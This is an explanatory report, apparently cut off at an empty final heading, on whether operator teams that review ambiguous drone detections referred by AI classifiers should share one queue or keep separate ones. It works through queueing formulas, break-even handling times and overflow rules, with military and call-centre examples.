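# Shared Referral Queues in Operator Teams: Efficiency Gains, Coordination Costs and Surge Staffing

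## How referrals reach a team of operators

Autonomous vehicles and sensors mostly work without help, but occasionally one meets something its software cannot classify safely. The case, called a referral, then usually goes to a person. When several operators are on duty, referrals can enter one shared queue, from which any free operator takes the next, or each operator can handle only the referrals from a fixed set of vehicles. Aviation researchers call the overall arrangement an m:N operation, which Saephan and Sadler define in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* as a team of m remote pilots who together manage N aircraft, normally with N larger than m.

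In a hypothetical command post, five operators supervise forty surveillance drones. A classifier, a program trained to recognise military equipment, scans the video. It puts clear detections straight onto the map and sends ambiguous ones, such as a possible decoy, to the operators. Ukraine's armed forces use a similar system. In the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, describes an operator with thirty live drone feeds on one screen. An AI platform called Avengers raises an alert beside one of the feeds. A person reviews the image, classifies the object only as far as the evidence allows ("car", "howitzer", "unknown") and publishes it on a shared map. Andreasen writes as an advocate who wants the US Army to buy the system, but he is specific about the steps.

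According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, the Avengers software finds 70% of the enemy equipment visible in the video and takes 2.2 seconds per item, while a human operator makes the final decision on targets. The 30% that the software misses is never referred to an operator, so changing how the operators are organised will not recover it.

Opponents create some of the ambiguity deliberately. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) describes Russian trucks painted in zebra stripes, a pattern unlikely to appear in a classifier's training data. The Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues for "good enough" decoys, partly because more weapons now recognise threats automatically. Paint and decoys can therefore add to the operators' workload.

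### One referral, step by step

Suppose drone 17 films a long vehicle at the edge of a wood. The vehicle has the outline of a rocket launcher, but its engine gives off no heat. The classifier scores "launcher" and "decoy" almost equally and raises a flag, and the drone starts to circle. All five operators are busy, so the flag waits until one of them finishes a case and selects it. To rebuild the context, she watches the video and checks where the drone has been and whether anyone has reported a launcher in the area. She decides the vehicle is probably a decoy and instructs the drone to make one more pass from the north, and the drone resumes its mission.

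Handling time runs from when the operator selects the flag to when the drone has its instruction. It includes the time she needs to understand the case, which is easy to forget because she appears to be doing nothing. In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey likewise treat handling time as the sum of the times for the separate steps.

The drone is waiting throughout this process. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, split such waits into parts and measured them in a simulator, where each of twelve people supervised four drones. Once an operator had turned to a drone in trouble, solving the problem took 81.5 seconds on average. Waits in the queue, while the operator dealt with another drone, averaged 35 seconds. By far the longest waits, at 264 seconds, occurred when an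 otherwise idle operator had not noticed that a drone needed help, typically because they had forgotten it and left it circling. The simulation ran several times faster than real time and the group was small, so these times do not carry over to a command post, but their ranking is more useful. A flag should shorten unnoticed waits by alerting the operator to the problem, although operators can still miss a flag among forty feeds.

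The operators in that experiment lacked situation awareness, which is knowledge of what a vehicle is doing, what surrounds it and what is likely to happen next. Researchers usually divide it into three levels. With drone 17, the operator has to perceive the vehicle by the wood, comprehend what the absence of tracks leading up to it means, and project what a real launcher would do, which is probably to drive off within minutes. An operator who has followed drone 17 all morning already has most of this awareness, while one who takes the flag without that background has to build it up.

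Cummings and Mitchell used the term "cognitive reorientation" for the process of coming to understand a drone's situation, but they could not measure how long it took. Their software logged cursor movements and clicks, so they could tell when a person was working on a given drone but not when that person had understood the situation. This matters because reorientation is the part of handling time that a shared queue is likely to lengthen.

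A handoff is the transfer of a vehicle or an open case from one operator to another. If drone 17 raises a new flag on its second pass and a different operator picks it up, a handoff has occurred, even if nobody intended one. Andreasen complains that each handoff in the American reporting chain takes time and risks losing context while the target drives under cover.

Decision ownership means that it is clear who must decide a given referral and answer for the decision. Two operators who see the same referral may both open it, or each may assume that the other has it. In the simulator that Gao and colleagues used for pairs of operators, a label on both screens showed when one partner was steering a robot by hand. Such a label prevents duplicated work but does not establish who answers for the result.

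### Rates and loads

The arrival rate is the number of referrals that arrive per unit of time. In the example, each drone raises a flag every five minutes on average, so forty drones produce 8 referrals a minute, or 1.6 for each of the five operators. The mean handling time is 30 seconds.

Utilisation is the share of an operator's time spent handling referrals. Here it is 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, or 80%. The offered load is the team's arrival rate multiplied by the mean handling time, and it gives the number of operators the work would keep fully busy: 8 × 0.5 = 4. With team arrival rate λ, mean handling time s and m operators, the offered load is λs and the utilisation is λs/m. Four operators could do the work only if every referral arrived just as one of them became free. The team has a fifth operator because referrals don't arrive with that timing.

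These numbers are illustrative but close to measured ones. Gao and colleagues set their software to prompt an operator to switch robots after 30 seconds, partly because operators in an earlier search-and-rescue experiment had needed about 35 seconds from selecting a robot to marking a victim on the map. Radio calls are shorter. Saephan and Sadler, who work at NASA, found that recorded calls between remote pilots and air traffic controllers averaged about 14 seconds. They used that average in a simulation of one pilot with up to twelve air taxis. With twelve aircraft, the radio alone kept the pilot busy 80% of the time.

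That level of utilisation is demanding. In one simulated half-hour, the pilot talked for eleven and a half minutes without a break. The simulation also assumed that the pilot moved from one call to the next instantly, which Saephan and Sadler themselves call unrealistic. Earlier studies they cite found that performance suffers when utilisation is below 40% or above 70%, but Saephan and Sadler are not sure that this range holds for m:N operations.

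The command post in the example is already under strain, so small changes matter a good deal. If each referral took 7.5 seconds longer, perhaps because the operator had to relearn the case, utilisation would reach 100% and the line of waiting flags would grow without limit. Enough extra flags would have the same effect, because the five operators can clear at most ten referrals a minute. A surge is a period in which referrals arrive faster than the team on duty can handle them.

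### Who takes the next flag

Under a shared queue, which many writers call pooling, the flag from drone 17 joins a single line with those from the other thirty-nine drones, and the first free operator takes it. Under divided control, the flag goes to the operator responsible for drones 17 to 24 and waits for that person even if the other four operators are idle. Gao and colleagues call this a "sector" arrangement and point out that air traffic control works this way.

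Utilisation averages 80% whether operators share one queue or each control their own drones, provided that handling time stays the same. The argument for sharing is that it shortens waits, because no referral is left unattended while an operator is idle. Under divided control, each operator has fewer drones to follow and knows them better, and nobody needs to ask whose case it is. Sharing tends to bring a coordination cost, meaning the time and errors that come from splitting work among several people, for example through talking, duplicated effort or relearning a case.

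A command post can also choose an arrangement between the two extremes. It can form small groups that each share a queue, with two operators covering sixteen drones and the other three covering the remaining twenty-four. Or it can keep divided control, with eight drones per operator, but allow borrowing, so that a free operator may take a flag from a colleague who is falling behind. Psychologists who study teams call this backup behaviour, a term that also covers correcting a teammate's mistakes. Borrowing needs a rule for when it starts, because otherwise the free operator has the extra work of watching the colleague's queue.

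Operators also mix shared and divided work without being told to. Gao and colleagues told some pairs to share twenty-four robots, but some of these pairs divided them up anyway, by robot number or by location on the map, and changed the plan as they went along. Others called out the number of each robot as they started on it. Gao and colleagues thought that such habits reduced the effort of coordination while still letting operators even out the load, but they expected coordination to become harder in larger teams. Operators may therefore use a different arrangement from the one in their unit's written procedures, and anyone who measures a team ought to check which one is in use.

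### How a referral differs from a telephone call

Lessons from call centres, the familiar example of a shared queue, don't fully carry over to the command post, because a caller can explain the problem to whoever picks up. An operator who takes a referral from Drone 17 has to get its history elsewhere, including the earlier passes, the sightings by other crews, and perhaps a colleague's doubt an hour ago about the same wood. DELTA, the Ukrainian system that holds the shared map, attaches much of this to the object itself, including images, times, previous observations and the handle of the person who reported it, so that later users can read the record or contact the source directly. This makes it easier for a newcomer to take over a case, although reading the record still takes part of the thirty seconds.

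A referral may also expire. Unlike a caller who hangs up and can ring again, a launcher that has driven into the trees is gone. In Gao and colleagues' model, an event that waits longer than a set time leaves the queue and counts as a missed victim. The average wait is therefore an incomplete measure for the command post, and the share of referrals handled in time may matter more. A robot in the model also cannot raise a new event until an operator has dealt with its open one or that event has expired. If the same is true of a drone that circles while it waits, a team that falls behind will receive fewer new flags, and the queue will look shorter than it should because the waiting drones have stopped searching.

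Finally, someone must answer for the result. Under the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon system that cannot complete an engagement within its commander's and operator's intentions must break off or "obtain additional operator input", which is in effect a referral. The directive also requires those who authorise, direct or operate such systems to do so with care. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would cover a weapon that acts on the detections of the surveillance drones in the example, but not the drones themselves. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a US Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill goes a little further and would have commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

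None of this wording specifies which member of a team of five is responsible, and the team may have little time to work it out. A 2026 opinion article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to accept or reject a target recommended by an AI system, under a standard that, the writer argues, published Australian doctrine has yet to define. If drone 17's referral fed a decision of that kind, sixty seconds in the queue would leave an operator just enough time to handle it and none to consult anybody. In September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, questioned before a US congressional commission whether one person who supervises several AI systems can spot a wrong recommendation and step in before harm occurs (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,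 critics warn*). "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told the commission. Making an operator responsible for a decision only because he or she happened to be free may not demonstrate control either.

### What the evidence can show

Queueing theory can give the exact gain from sharing, but only for operators who are interchangeable and know every case equally well. Simulator experiments use real people, who talk, forget and help each other. However, the participants are often students and the sessions are short. Gao and colleagues, for example, tested 24 pairs in 25-minute runs. Hospitals and shops offer longer records of people working under the habits and incentives of their actual jobs, but those jobs involve patients and customers rather than drones. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 produced a real surge, as driverless taxis sent a rush of requests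 to their remote staff, but it is a single event with nothing to compare it to.

Public measurements from working command posts are scarce. One is the 2024 figure in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*. Spread evenly over the week, 12,000 detections come to about 1.2 a minute for the entire country, fewer than one operator receives in the example. At 30 seconds each, they would take up six-tenths of one person's time. That average is a poor basis for staffing a front line because detections bunch together when fighting flares up. The weekly total doesn't show this bunching or how long a person spent on each detection.

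Andreasen suggests that exercises should record how long a unit takes to get from a detection to the right decision about whether to engage, how often someone has to copy data by hand, how good the recorded history of each target is, and how well the unit carries on when its links degrade. Adding a time stamp when an operator selects the case would make the time from detection to decision more useful by separating waiting from handling.

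## Why queueing theory favours one shared queue

Under divided control, a flag can wait for one busy operator while another is idle. Pooling prevents this because no server is idle while a customer is waiting (Sunar, Tu and Ziya, 2021).

The five operators in the example are idle 20% of the time under either arrangement, but under divided control much of that idle time occurs while flags are waiting for another operator.

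### The standard model

To quantify this, queueing theorists usually start with a simple model called the M/M/m queue, where m is the number of operators. Referrals arrive at random, independently of one another and at a constant average rate. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, which means many short cases and a few long ones. Under this distribution, the time an operator has already spent on a case does not help predict how much longer it will take. The operators are identical and take cases in order of arrival. Saephan and Sadler used the one-operator version for their remote pilot and suggest the general version for teams.

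In this model, when two operators each control their own drones at 80% utilisation, one is idle while a flag waits for the other about a quarter of the time. With five operators, at least one is idle while a flag waits for another two-thirds of the time.

Sharing also evens out the flow of work, because a busy spell in one group usually coincides with an ordinary or quiet spell elsewhere. *Efficiency evaluation for pooling resources in health care* describes this as a portfolio effect. Eight drones that together average 1.6 flags a minute will produce four or more in about one minute out of thirteen. For all forty drones, a burst of the same relative size would be twenty or more flags in a minute, which happens about once in 4,000 minutes.

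Smith and Whitt (1981), in *Resource Sharing for Efficiency in Traffic Systems*, proved that merging such queues shortens the average wait. Telephone engineers had long relied on the principle, expecting a group of ten lines and a group of eight to block fewer calls if combined into one group of eighteen. Many assumed that the proof was trivial or already published, but Smith and Whitt pointed out that it was neither. They supplied proofs for systems that turn callers away when every line is busy and for systems in which callers wait.

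One of Smith and Whitt's methods compares a shared queue with separate queues by giving both the same flags at the same moments and the same list of handling times, assigned in the order in which operators start the cases. With a shared queue, the next case starts as soon as any operator is free, whereas with separate queues it may have to wait for one particular operator. The first case to start therefore starts no later with a shared queue, and the same is true of the second and every later one, so the shared system never has more unfinished cases than the separate ones. The argument does not require exponential handling times or random arrivals, so the direction of the result holds well beyond the standard model. It does require handling times to have the same distribution in all the merged queues, a condition that Smith and Whitt call crucial.

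The theorem concerns the average over all cases, so some cases can wait longer in a shared queue. Suppose fighting breaks out in one operator's area and raises her utilisation to 90%, while a colleague with a quiet area is at 30%. With 30-second cases, the formulas derived below give an average wait of 270 seconds for her flags and 13 for his. If the two share a queue, flags from both areas wait 17 seconds on average, which is four seconds longer than before for the quiet area and more than four minutes shorter for the busy one.

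### From one operator to two

The wait for a single operator follows from two relations. Let W be the average wait, s the mean handling time, λ the arrival rate and L the average number of cases that a new flag finds ahead of it, including the one on the operator's screen. Each of those cases takes s on average. This is true even of the case in progress, because of the peculiarity of the exponential distribution, so W = L·s. The other relation is Little's law, a general result of queueing theory: the average number of cases present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time that each one stays. A case stays for its wait plus its handling, so L = λ(W + s). Putting the two together, and writing ρ for the utilisation λs, gives W = ρ(W + s), and therefore

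W = s·ρ/(1 − ρ).

In the running example, a flag that needs 30 seconds of attention waits an average of 30 × 0.8/0.2 = 120 seconds. Because the formula divides by 1 − ρ, the wait rises steeply with utilisation, from 30 seconds at 50% to 270 seconds at 90%. Saephan and Sadler applied the same formula to a pilot with twelve air taxis, who was also busy 80% of the time, and obtained a mean wait of 56 seconds for a 14-second radio call.

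If two operators share the flags from sixteen drones, the arrival rate doubles, so λs = 2ρ. A new flag waits only if both operators are busy, which happens with probability C. While both are working, they finish a case every s/2 on average. A flag that has to wait is handled once they have finished one case for each flag ahead of it in line, plus one more. By Little's law, the line holds λW flags on average, so W = (s/2)(λW + C). Since λs/2 = ρ, this simplifies to W = s·C/(2(1 − ρ)).

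Three facts are enough to find C. Here, p₀ is the probability that there are no cases, and p₁ is the probability that there is exactly one.

- In the long run the pair moves from no cases to one as often as it moves back, so λp₀ = p₁/s, or p₁ = 2ρp₀.
- The average number of busy operators equals the offered load, so p₁ + 2C = 2ρ.
- The probabilities add up to one, so p₀ + p₁ + C = 1.

Solving these gives C = 2ρ²/(1 + ρ), which is 71% at 80% utilisation. The average wait is then

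W = s·ρ²/(1 − ρ²),

or 30 × 0.64/0.36 = 53 seconds. Pairing the operators has cut the wait from 120 seconds to 53 without adding anybody or making anyone work faster.

Dividing the second formula by the first shows that pairing multiplies the wait by ρ/(1 + ρ). At 40% utilisation the wait falls by more than two-thirds, from 20 seconds to 6. At 90% it falls by a little over half, from 270 seconds to 128. A busy team therefore saves more seconds but a smaller proportion of its wait. The factor approaches one half near full load, because two operators who are almost never idle behave like one operator who works twice as fast.

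### Larger teams and the Erlang C formula

For any number of operators, the probability that a flag has to wait comes from the Erlang C formula, which takes its name from the Danish telephone engineer A. K. Erlang. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, give it in a form that, with m operators and an offered load a = λs, reads

C = (aᵐ/m!) / [(1 − ρ)(1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵐ⁻¹/(m − 1)!) + aᵐ/m!].

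The average wait is C·s/(m(1 − ρ)). Setting m to 1 or 2 reproduces the two results above. In the table, utilisation stays at 80% and handling time at 30 seconds, and each additional operator comes with eight more drones.

| Operators sharing one queue | Flags per minute | Flags that have to wait | Average wait | Flags that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 80% | 120 s | 54% |
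| 2 | 3.2 | 71% | 53 s | 32% |
| 3 | 4.8 | 65% | 32 s | 19% |
| 4 | 6.4 | 60% | 22 s | 12% |
| 5 | 8 | 55% | 17 s | 7% |
| 10 | 16 | 41% | 6 s | under 1% |

When five operators share a queue, more than half the flags still have to wait, but for much less time. A flag that finds all five operators busy waits an average of 30 seconds, because one of the five finishes a case every six seconds. Under divided control, a flag that finds its operator busy waits an average of 150 seconds.

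Most of the gain comes from the first few operators who join. Pairing two operators cuts the average wait by 67 seconds, a third operator cuts another 21, a fourth 10 and a fifth 6. Going from five operators to ten saves about 10 seconds more. Cook ran a similar calculation at 80% load in *Queueing and Economies of Scale* and noted that diminishing returns set in immediately. A commander who has reasons to keep teams small, such as local knowledge or clear decision ownership, can therefore still get most of the benefit of pooling. If two of the five operators share sixteen drones and the other three share twenty-four, the average wait is about 41 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for a single queue. This split achieves about three-quarters of the possible saving.

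A related result applies to teams that keep divided control but share some capacity. Tsitsiklis and Xu (2012), in *On the Power of (Even a Little) Resource Pooling*, analysed a system in which most capacity is tied to local stations and a small fraction is free to help elsewhere, for example at the station with the most work. In the command post, this would be one floating operator who always goes to the longest line. With fully separate queues, moving from 90% load to 99% makes the delay roughly ten times as long. With even a small shared fraction, delay grows only logarithmically as spare capacity shrinks, so the same move roughly doubles it. These results are limits for a very large number of stations under very heavy load, far from the conditions of a team of five, but they support the idea that a little borrowing between operators can greatly reduce delay.

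Under divided control, the command post would need about eleven operators instead of five to bring the average wait down to 17 seconds, and each would be busy only 36% of the time. A team with a shared queue could also take on more work instead of shortening waits. According to *Understanding the Efficiency of Multi-Server Service Systems*, the appropriate utilisation typically rises with the number of servers, though more variable arrivals and handling times lower it. Five operators with a shared queue could accept about 9.5 flags a minute before the average wait returned to 120 seconds. They would then be busy 95% of the time. The formula does not account for fatigue, and in the studies that Saephan and Sadler cite, people's performance begins to suffer at 70%.

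### What the model leaves out

Gao and colleagues simulated their operator teams instead of relying on formulas like these, because some of the formulas' strict assumptions don't hold for people who supervise robots together. Exponential handling times are probably the least realistic assumption in the standard model, but they do little harm, and the other assumptions matter more. In an exponential distribution the standard deviation equals the mean, whereas the radio calls that Saephan and Sadler measured with twelve aircraft averaged 13.6 seconds with a standard deviation of only 4.9. If referrals varied as little as that, the wait for a single operator would fall from 120 seconds to about 68, and the wait in a shared queue would fall by roughly the same proportion. The waits in the table would be too high, but sharing a queue would still shorten them.

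Operators in a command post are rarely identical. One may be new, another may know thermal images well, and only some may have the authority to decide certain cases. Differences in speed alone can strengthen the argument for sharing a queue. If one operator needs 20 seconds per flag and another needs 40, and each has a separate queue receiving 1.6 flags a minute, the slower one's backlog grows without limit while the faster one is idle almost half the time. Differences in skill or authority weaken the argument, because the next free operator may be the wrong person for the case. The model covers only time, so a quick wrong decision counts the same as a quick right one.

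The comparison also assumes a handling time of 30 seconds under both arrangements, but sharing is likely to lengthen it because operators know each drone less well.

The assumption of independent arrivals is also doubtful, because one event in a battle can trigger many flags. Three drones may film the same convoy, or an opponent may jam a whole valley. The doctoral thesis *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022) reports a finding by Patuwo, Disney and McNickle that correlation between arrivals can make the average queue more than thirty times as long. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models a civilian case similar to the command post, a centre whose remote staff help driverless cars. When a car predicts trouble, it sends its situation to the centre, where software generates several possible futures. Each future goes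 to the staff as a separate task, so one request arrives as a batch of tasks. Daw and colleagues found that these batches have a pronounced effect on the centre's performance.

Whether sharing helps with a batch of flags depends on how the flags are distributed among operators. If all three drones that film the convoy belong to one operator, divided control puts all three flags in her queue, while a shared queue can spread them over three people. If jamming makes all forty drones raise a flag at the same moment, every operator is busy and sharing doesn't help. For example, if each case takes exactly 30 seconds, five operators start the last flag after three and a half minutes, whether they share one queue of forty or each work through a queue of eight.

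Arrivals can also depend on the queue, since a drone that circles while it waits may raise no new flags. Smith and Whitt's general proof excludes this kind of feedback, and one can easily construct examples with feedback in which sharing does not help. Comparing the command post's average waits under the two arrangements is then unfair, because the faster team also does more work. The number of drones searching at any moment would be a better measure.

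The model also treats a second flag from drone 17 as unrelated to the first, so any operator can handle it in the same average time. In practice, the operator who handled the first flag already knows some of the context and can handle the second faster. Divided control always sends the second flag to that operator, while a shared queue with five equally busy operators does so about one time in five.

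Finally, flags in the model never expire. When flags have a deadline, the last column of the table is more useful than the average wait. If handling takes 30 seconds, a flag that waits more than a minute will miss a ninety-second limit. This happens to 54% of flags under divided control but only 7% when five operators share a queue. Such long waits are typical of separate queues, and *Chasing Tails* (Kagan, Hyndman and Davis, 2026) cites earlier work in which dedicated queues produced more of them. The 54% and 7% figures assume that nobody removes expired flags. If the software did remove them, the lines would be shorter, but some targets would go unexamined. Deadlines also make the order of work important. An operator who always takes the oldest flag first may spend 30 seconds on a launcher that has already left while a new one, still in view, waits.

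## When the same theory favours separate queues

The argument for sharing assumes that operators work as fast from a shared queue as from their own, and that all referrals take similar amounts of time. If either assumption fails badly enough, the same formulas favour separate queues. The command post is hypothetical, so its figures are only illustrative.

### How much extra handling time a team can absorb

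Let x be the factor by which sharing lengthens handling time. If x is 1.1, a referral that took 30 seconds under divided control takes 33 seconds under a shared queue. The factor covers every coordination cost that takes an operator's time. Gao and colleagues treat conversation similarly in their simulation, adding its length to the handling time. They also assume that conversation makes it more likely that someone corrects an error, a benefit that x leaves out.

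The fair comparison is total time, from the flag to the new instruction, because the drone circles while an operator relearns the case just as it does while the flag waits. For an operator with her own queue, the total is the wait plus the handling time, sρ/(1 − ρ) + s, or s/(1 − ρ). When two operators share, handling time becomes xs and utilisation becomes ρx, and the two-operator formula gives a total of xs/(1 − ρ²x²). Sharing breaks even when the two totals are equal:

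x/(1 − ρ²x²) = 1/(1 − ρ), or ρ²x² + (1 − ρ)x − 1 = 0.

At 80% utilisation, the positive solution is x = 1.10. Pairing two operators at that load saved 67 seconds of waiting per flag, but about three extra seconds of handling would cancel the saving. The table gives the break-even at other loads. The figures for five operators come from solving the same comparison numerically with the Erlang C formula.

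| Utilisation under divided control | Break-even, two operators | Break-even, five operators | Extra handling time at which any shared queue grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 25% | 400% |
| 50% | 24% | 48% | 100% |
| 80% | 10% | 18% | 25% |
| 90% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

A busy team can absorb little extra handling time because its operators have little spare time. At 90% utilisation each operator is free 10% of the time, and handling that takes 5% longer uses up almost half of that spare time. Near full load, halving the spare time roughly doubles the wait, while pairing the operators roughly halves it, so the wait ends up about the same as with separate queues.

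The last column gives the extra handling time that brings utilisation to 100%. At 80% utilisation it is 25%, the same 7.5 seconds per flag that would overwhelm the five operators in the running example. Fifty operators with four hundred drones would be in the same position, since the work grows in proportion to the team. Sharing makes better use of idle time, but at 100% utilisation there is none left. Under divided control the same operators would keep their 30-second handling time and an average wait of two minutes.

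Tolerance is also low when the team has little to do. At 20% utilisation a flag waits only 7.5 seconds under divided control, so even removing that wait completely could not make up for more than 7.5 seconds of extra handling. For two operators, tolerance peaks at 25%, when utilisation is 40%. Wang and Zhou, in *Impact of Queue Configuration on Service Time*, likewise conclude from a model that sharing is most likely to hurt when load is very high or very low. The supermarket cashiers they studied took about 7% longer per customer in shared queues, an increase that two operators could absorb at 80% utilisation but not at 90%.

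### Why handling may take longer

Rothkopf and Rech (1987), in *Perspectives on Queues*, challenged the usual advice to combine queues, particularly queues of people. They argued that a combined queue can raise costs and service times, that customers may react badly, and that nobody had published a before-and-after study. They also pointed to jockeying, in which customers switch lines. If a waiting customer always switches as soon as another server becomes free, the average wait for similar customers is the same as in a single queue. A comparison that forbids jockeying therefore exaggerates the benefit of combining.

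The points about how customers feel about their place in line don't apply to drones. A shared queue is still harder to run at the command post, because every operator needs the video and history of forty drones instead of eight. Flags can't switch between separate queues on their own, so software or a colleague has to move them.

Lost familiarity is the most obvious reason for x to exceed one. Suppose an operator needs six extra seconds whenever someone else handled the drone's previous flag. When two equally busy operators share a queue, this happens half the time and adds an average of three seconds, or 10%, to handling time. With five operators, it happens four times out of five and adds 4.8 seconds, or 16%. The larger team can absorb more extra handling time, so at 80% utilisation both increases are just under the break-even. If the penalty were eight seconds, separate queues would be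 faster for both teams.

A shared queue can also weaken servers' sense of responsibility. Song, Roels and Armony (2020), in *When several lines are better than one*, use queueing theory and game theory to model servers who choose their own pace. Some servers care only about the customer in front of them, while others also feel responsible for the people still waiting, which is easier when those people are in the server's own line. Sharing remains better for standard tasks, but separate queues can be better for knowledge-intensive work, where the server decides how long a case needs.

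Referrals share features of both kinds. An operator who suspects a decoy decides how often to replay the video, but the choice of labels and the drone's next instruction may be fairly standard. It is also unclear whether working faster would be better. An operator who hurries because six flags are waiting in her own queue may classify them less carefully, and this would appear as an improvement in the comparison of total times.

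### Short and long referrals in one queue

Sharing can lengthen the average wait even if nobody works more slowly. Smith and Whitt's proof requires similar handling times, and without that condition sharing can shorten or lengthen the wait. Mandelbaum and Reiman, in *On Pooling in Queueing Networks*, note that the harm from combining unlike tasks has no upper limit.

The reason is variability, which queueing theorists measure with the squared coefficient of variation, c², the variance of the handling times divided by the square of their mean. It equals 1 for an exponential distribution. Under the Pollaczek–Khintchine formula, the average wait is (1 + c²)/2 times the wait in the standard model. The formula is exact for one operator and a reasonable approximation for several. Waits grow with c² because long cases take up a larger share of operators' time than of the caseload, so a new flag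 is disproportionately likely to arrive during a long case and have to wait for it to end.

Suppose one operator checks ambiguous images, averaging 30 seconds per check, and a colleague plans new routes for damaged drones, averaging five minutes per route. Both are busy 80% of the time, so ten image checks arrive for every rerouting. Handling times for each task follow an exponential distribution. With separate queues, image checks wait an average of 0.5 × 0.8/0.2 = 2 minutes and reroutings wait an average of 5 × 0.8/0.2 = 20 minutes. The average wait over all referrals is (10 × 2 + 20)/11, or 3.6 minutes.

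Now let the two operators share one queue and take cases strictly in order of arrival. The calculation has three steps:

- The mean handling time becomes (10 × 0.5 + 5)/11 = 0.91 minutes. With two operators at 80% utilisation, the standard model gives a wait of 0.91 × 0.64/0.36 = 1.6 minutes.
- The mixture has a c² of 5.05, because most cases are much shorter than the mean and a few are much longer. The correction factor is therefore 6.05/2, or about 3.
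- Multiplying the two gives an average wait of about 4.9 minutes for every referral, whatever its length.

In the shared queue, the wait for reroutings falls from 20 minutes to 4.9, but image checks, which make up ten of every eleven referrals, wait almost two and a half times as long as before. Ten image checks together wait 29 minutes longer and one rerouting waits 15 minutes less, so the average wait rises. A commander might still prefer the shared queue if a minute's delay to a rerouting did at least twice as much harm as a minute's delay to an image check. The shared queue is a poor choice if the images show launchers that may drive away.

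In *To Pool or Not to Pool in Call Centers*, van Dijk and van der Sluis (2008) split this result into two factors. The pooling factor is the benefit of pooling identical cases, which for two servers is ρ/(1 + ρ), or 0.44 in the example. The mix factor is (k + 1)²/4k, where k is the ratio of the long handling time to the short one. With k = 10 the mix factor is 3.03 and the product of the two is 1.34, so pooling raises the average wait by about a third. Their simulations with the same ratio and load agree with this approximation, and short calls in them waited 2.44 times as long after pooling.

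Under these formulas, when two operators at 80% utilisation share a queue, short cases wait longer than they would in a separate queue only if long cases take more than 3.5 times as long to handle. The average wait across all cases gets worse at a ratio of about seven. Modest differences between referrals therefore don't justify separate queues.

Merging queues delays short calls less in larger teams, but the delay shrinks slowly as teams grow. At the same load, with a ratio of ten, van Dijk and van der Sluis found that merging two groups of five servers still made short calls wait 1.9 times as long. Merging shortened the wait for short calls only when each group had about thirty servers, far more than the command post has.

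### Overflow rules and fast lines

These comparisons are between fully shared and fully separate queues. An overflow rule is an intermediate option that specifies when one operator may take cases from another's queue. Van Dijk and van der Sluis tested several such rules for two servers at 83% utilisation, with short and long calls lasting exactly one and ten minutes respectively. The table shows average waits in minutes.

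| Arrangement | Short calls | Long calls | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared queue, in order of arrival | 6.15 | 6.15 | 6.15 |
| Separate queues | 2.50 | 25.00 | 4.55 |
| Either server helps when its own queue is empty | 3.66 | 8.58 | 4.11 |
| Only the long-call server helps | 1.80 | 25.20 | 3.92 |
| Both help, with a switch to short calls when three are waiting | 2.24 | 10.03 | 2.95 |

In the fourth arrangement, short calls never wait behind a long call that has moved into their line. Under the last rule, either server helps when its own queue is empty, and the long-call server also switches to short calls whenever at least three are waiting. This rule shortens the wait for both kinds of call compared with separate queues.

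Much of the extra waiting in the shared queue comes from serving calls strictly in order of arrival. In a follow-up, *Pooling is not the answer*, van Dijk and van der Sluis (2009) let servers share all the work but always take a waiting short call first. With two servers at 90% utilisation, the average wait was 4.6 minutes, compared with 11.5 when calls were served in order of arrival and 8.2 with separate queues. Interrupting a long call whenever a short one arrived would have cut waits further, but they consider this generally impractical. An operator would also have to relearn the long case after each interruption.

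A separate fast line for short referrals is simpler to run, and it has a precedent in hospitals. *One at a Time?* (2026) cites work by Saghafian and colleagues in which a separate stream let patients with minor complaints see a doctor sooner. A fast line depends on sorting cases correctly when they arrive, which *Partitioning Customers into Service Groups* (Whitt, 1999) assumes. If the software mistakenly sends one rerouting in ten to the operator who checks images, her utilisation rises from 80% to 88% and the average wait in her line rises from 2 minutes to 6.7, which is longer than the 4.9 minutes in the fully shared queue. She could pass on any case that turns out to be long, but that would add a handoff.

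Overflow can also limit the loss of familiarity. Van Dijk and van der Sluis describe the Dutch motoring association ANWB, which considered linking its four regional call centres. With separate centres, 73% of callers got an answer within 30 seconds. Sending calls to another region as soon as they had to wait raised the figure to 98%, but 60% of calls reached an agent who knew less about the caller's region. Holding each call for 28 seconds before releasing it kept the figure at 96% and cut the share sent elsewhere to 20%.

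A command post could copy this rule by showing a flag to the other operators only after it has waited for a set time. Only the borrowed flags would then take longer because of coordination. If 20% of flags moved and each took 25% longer, average handling time would rise by 5% and utilisation from 80% to 84%, whereas full sharing with the same 25% increase would overwhelm the team. The 20% comes from the call centres, however, and a busy command post might need more borrowing, since 54% of flags in the running example wait more than a minute when queues are strictly separate. The delay also suits a response-time target that treats an answer after 29 seconds as no worse than one after two, but a launcher may be gone within 29 seconds.

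The small shared capacity that Tsitsiklis and Xu analysed still helps when operators do not always know how long their colleagues' queues are, for example because jamming cuts the links between them. Xu (2011), in *On the Power of Centralization in Distributed Processing*, found the same benefit, with the same limits, for a scheduler who can find the longest queue only some of the time and otherwise picks one at random. However, partial sharing needs careful design. Mandelbaum and Reiman point out that when cases pass through several stations, merging only some of the stations can make a stable system unstable.

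### Assigning each referral on arrival

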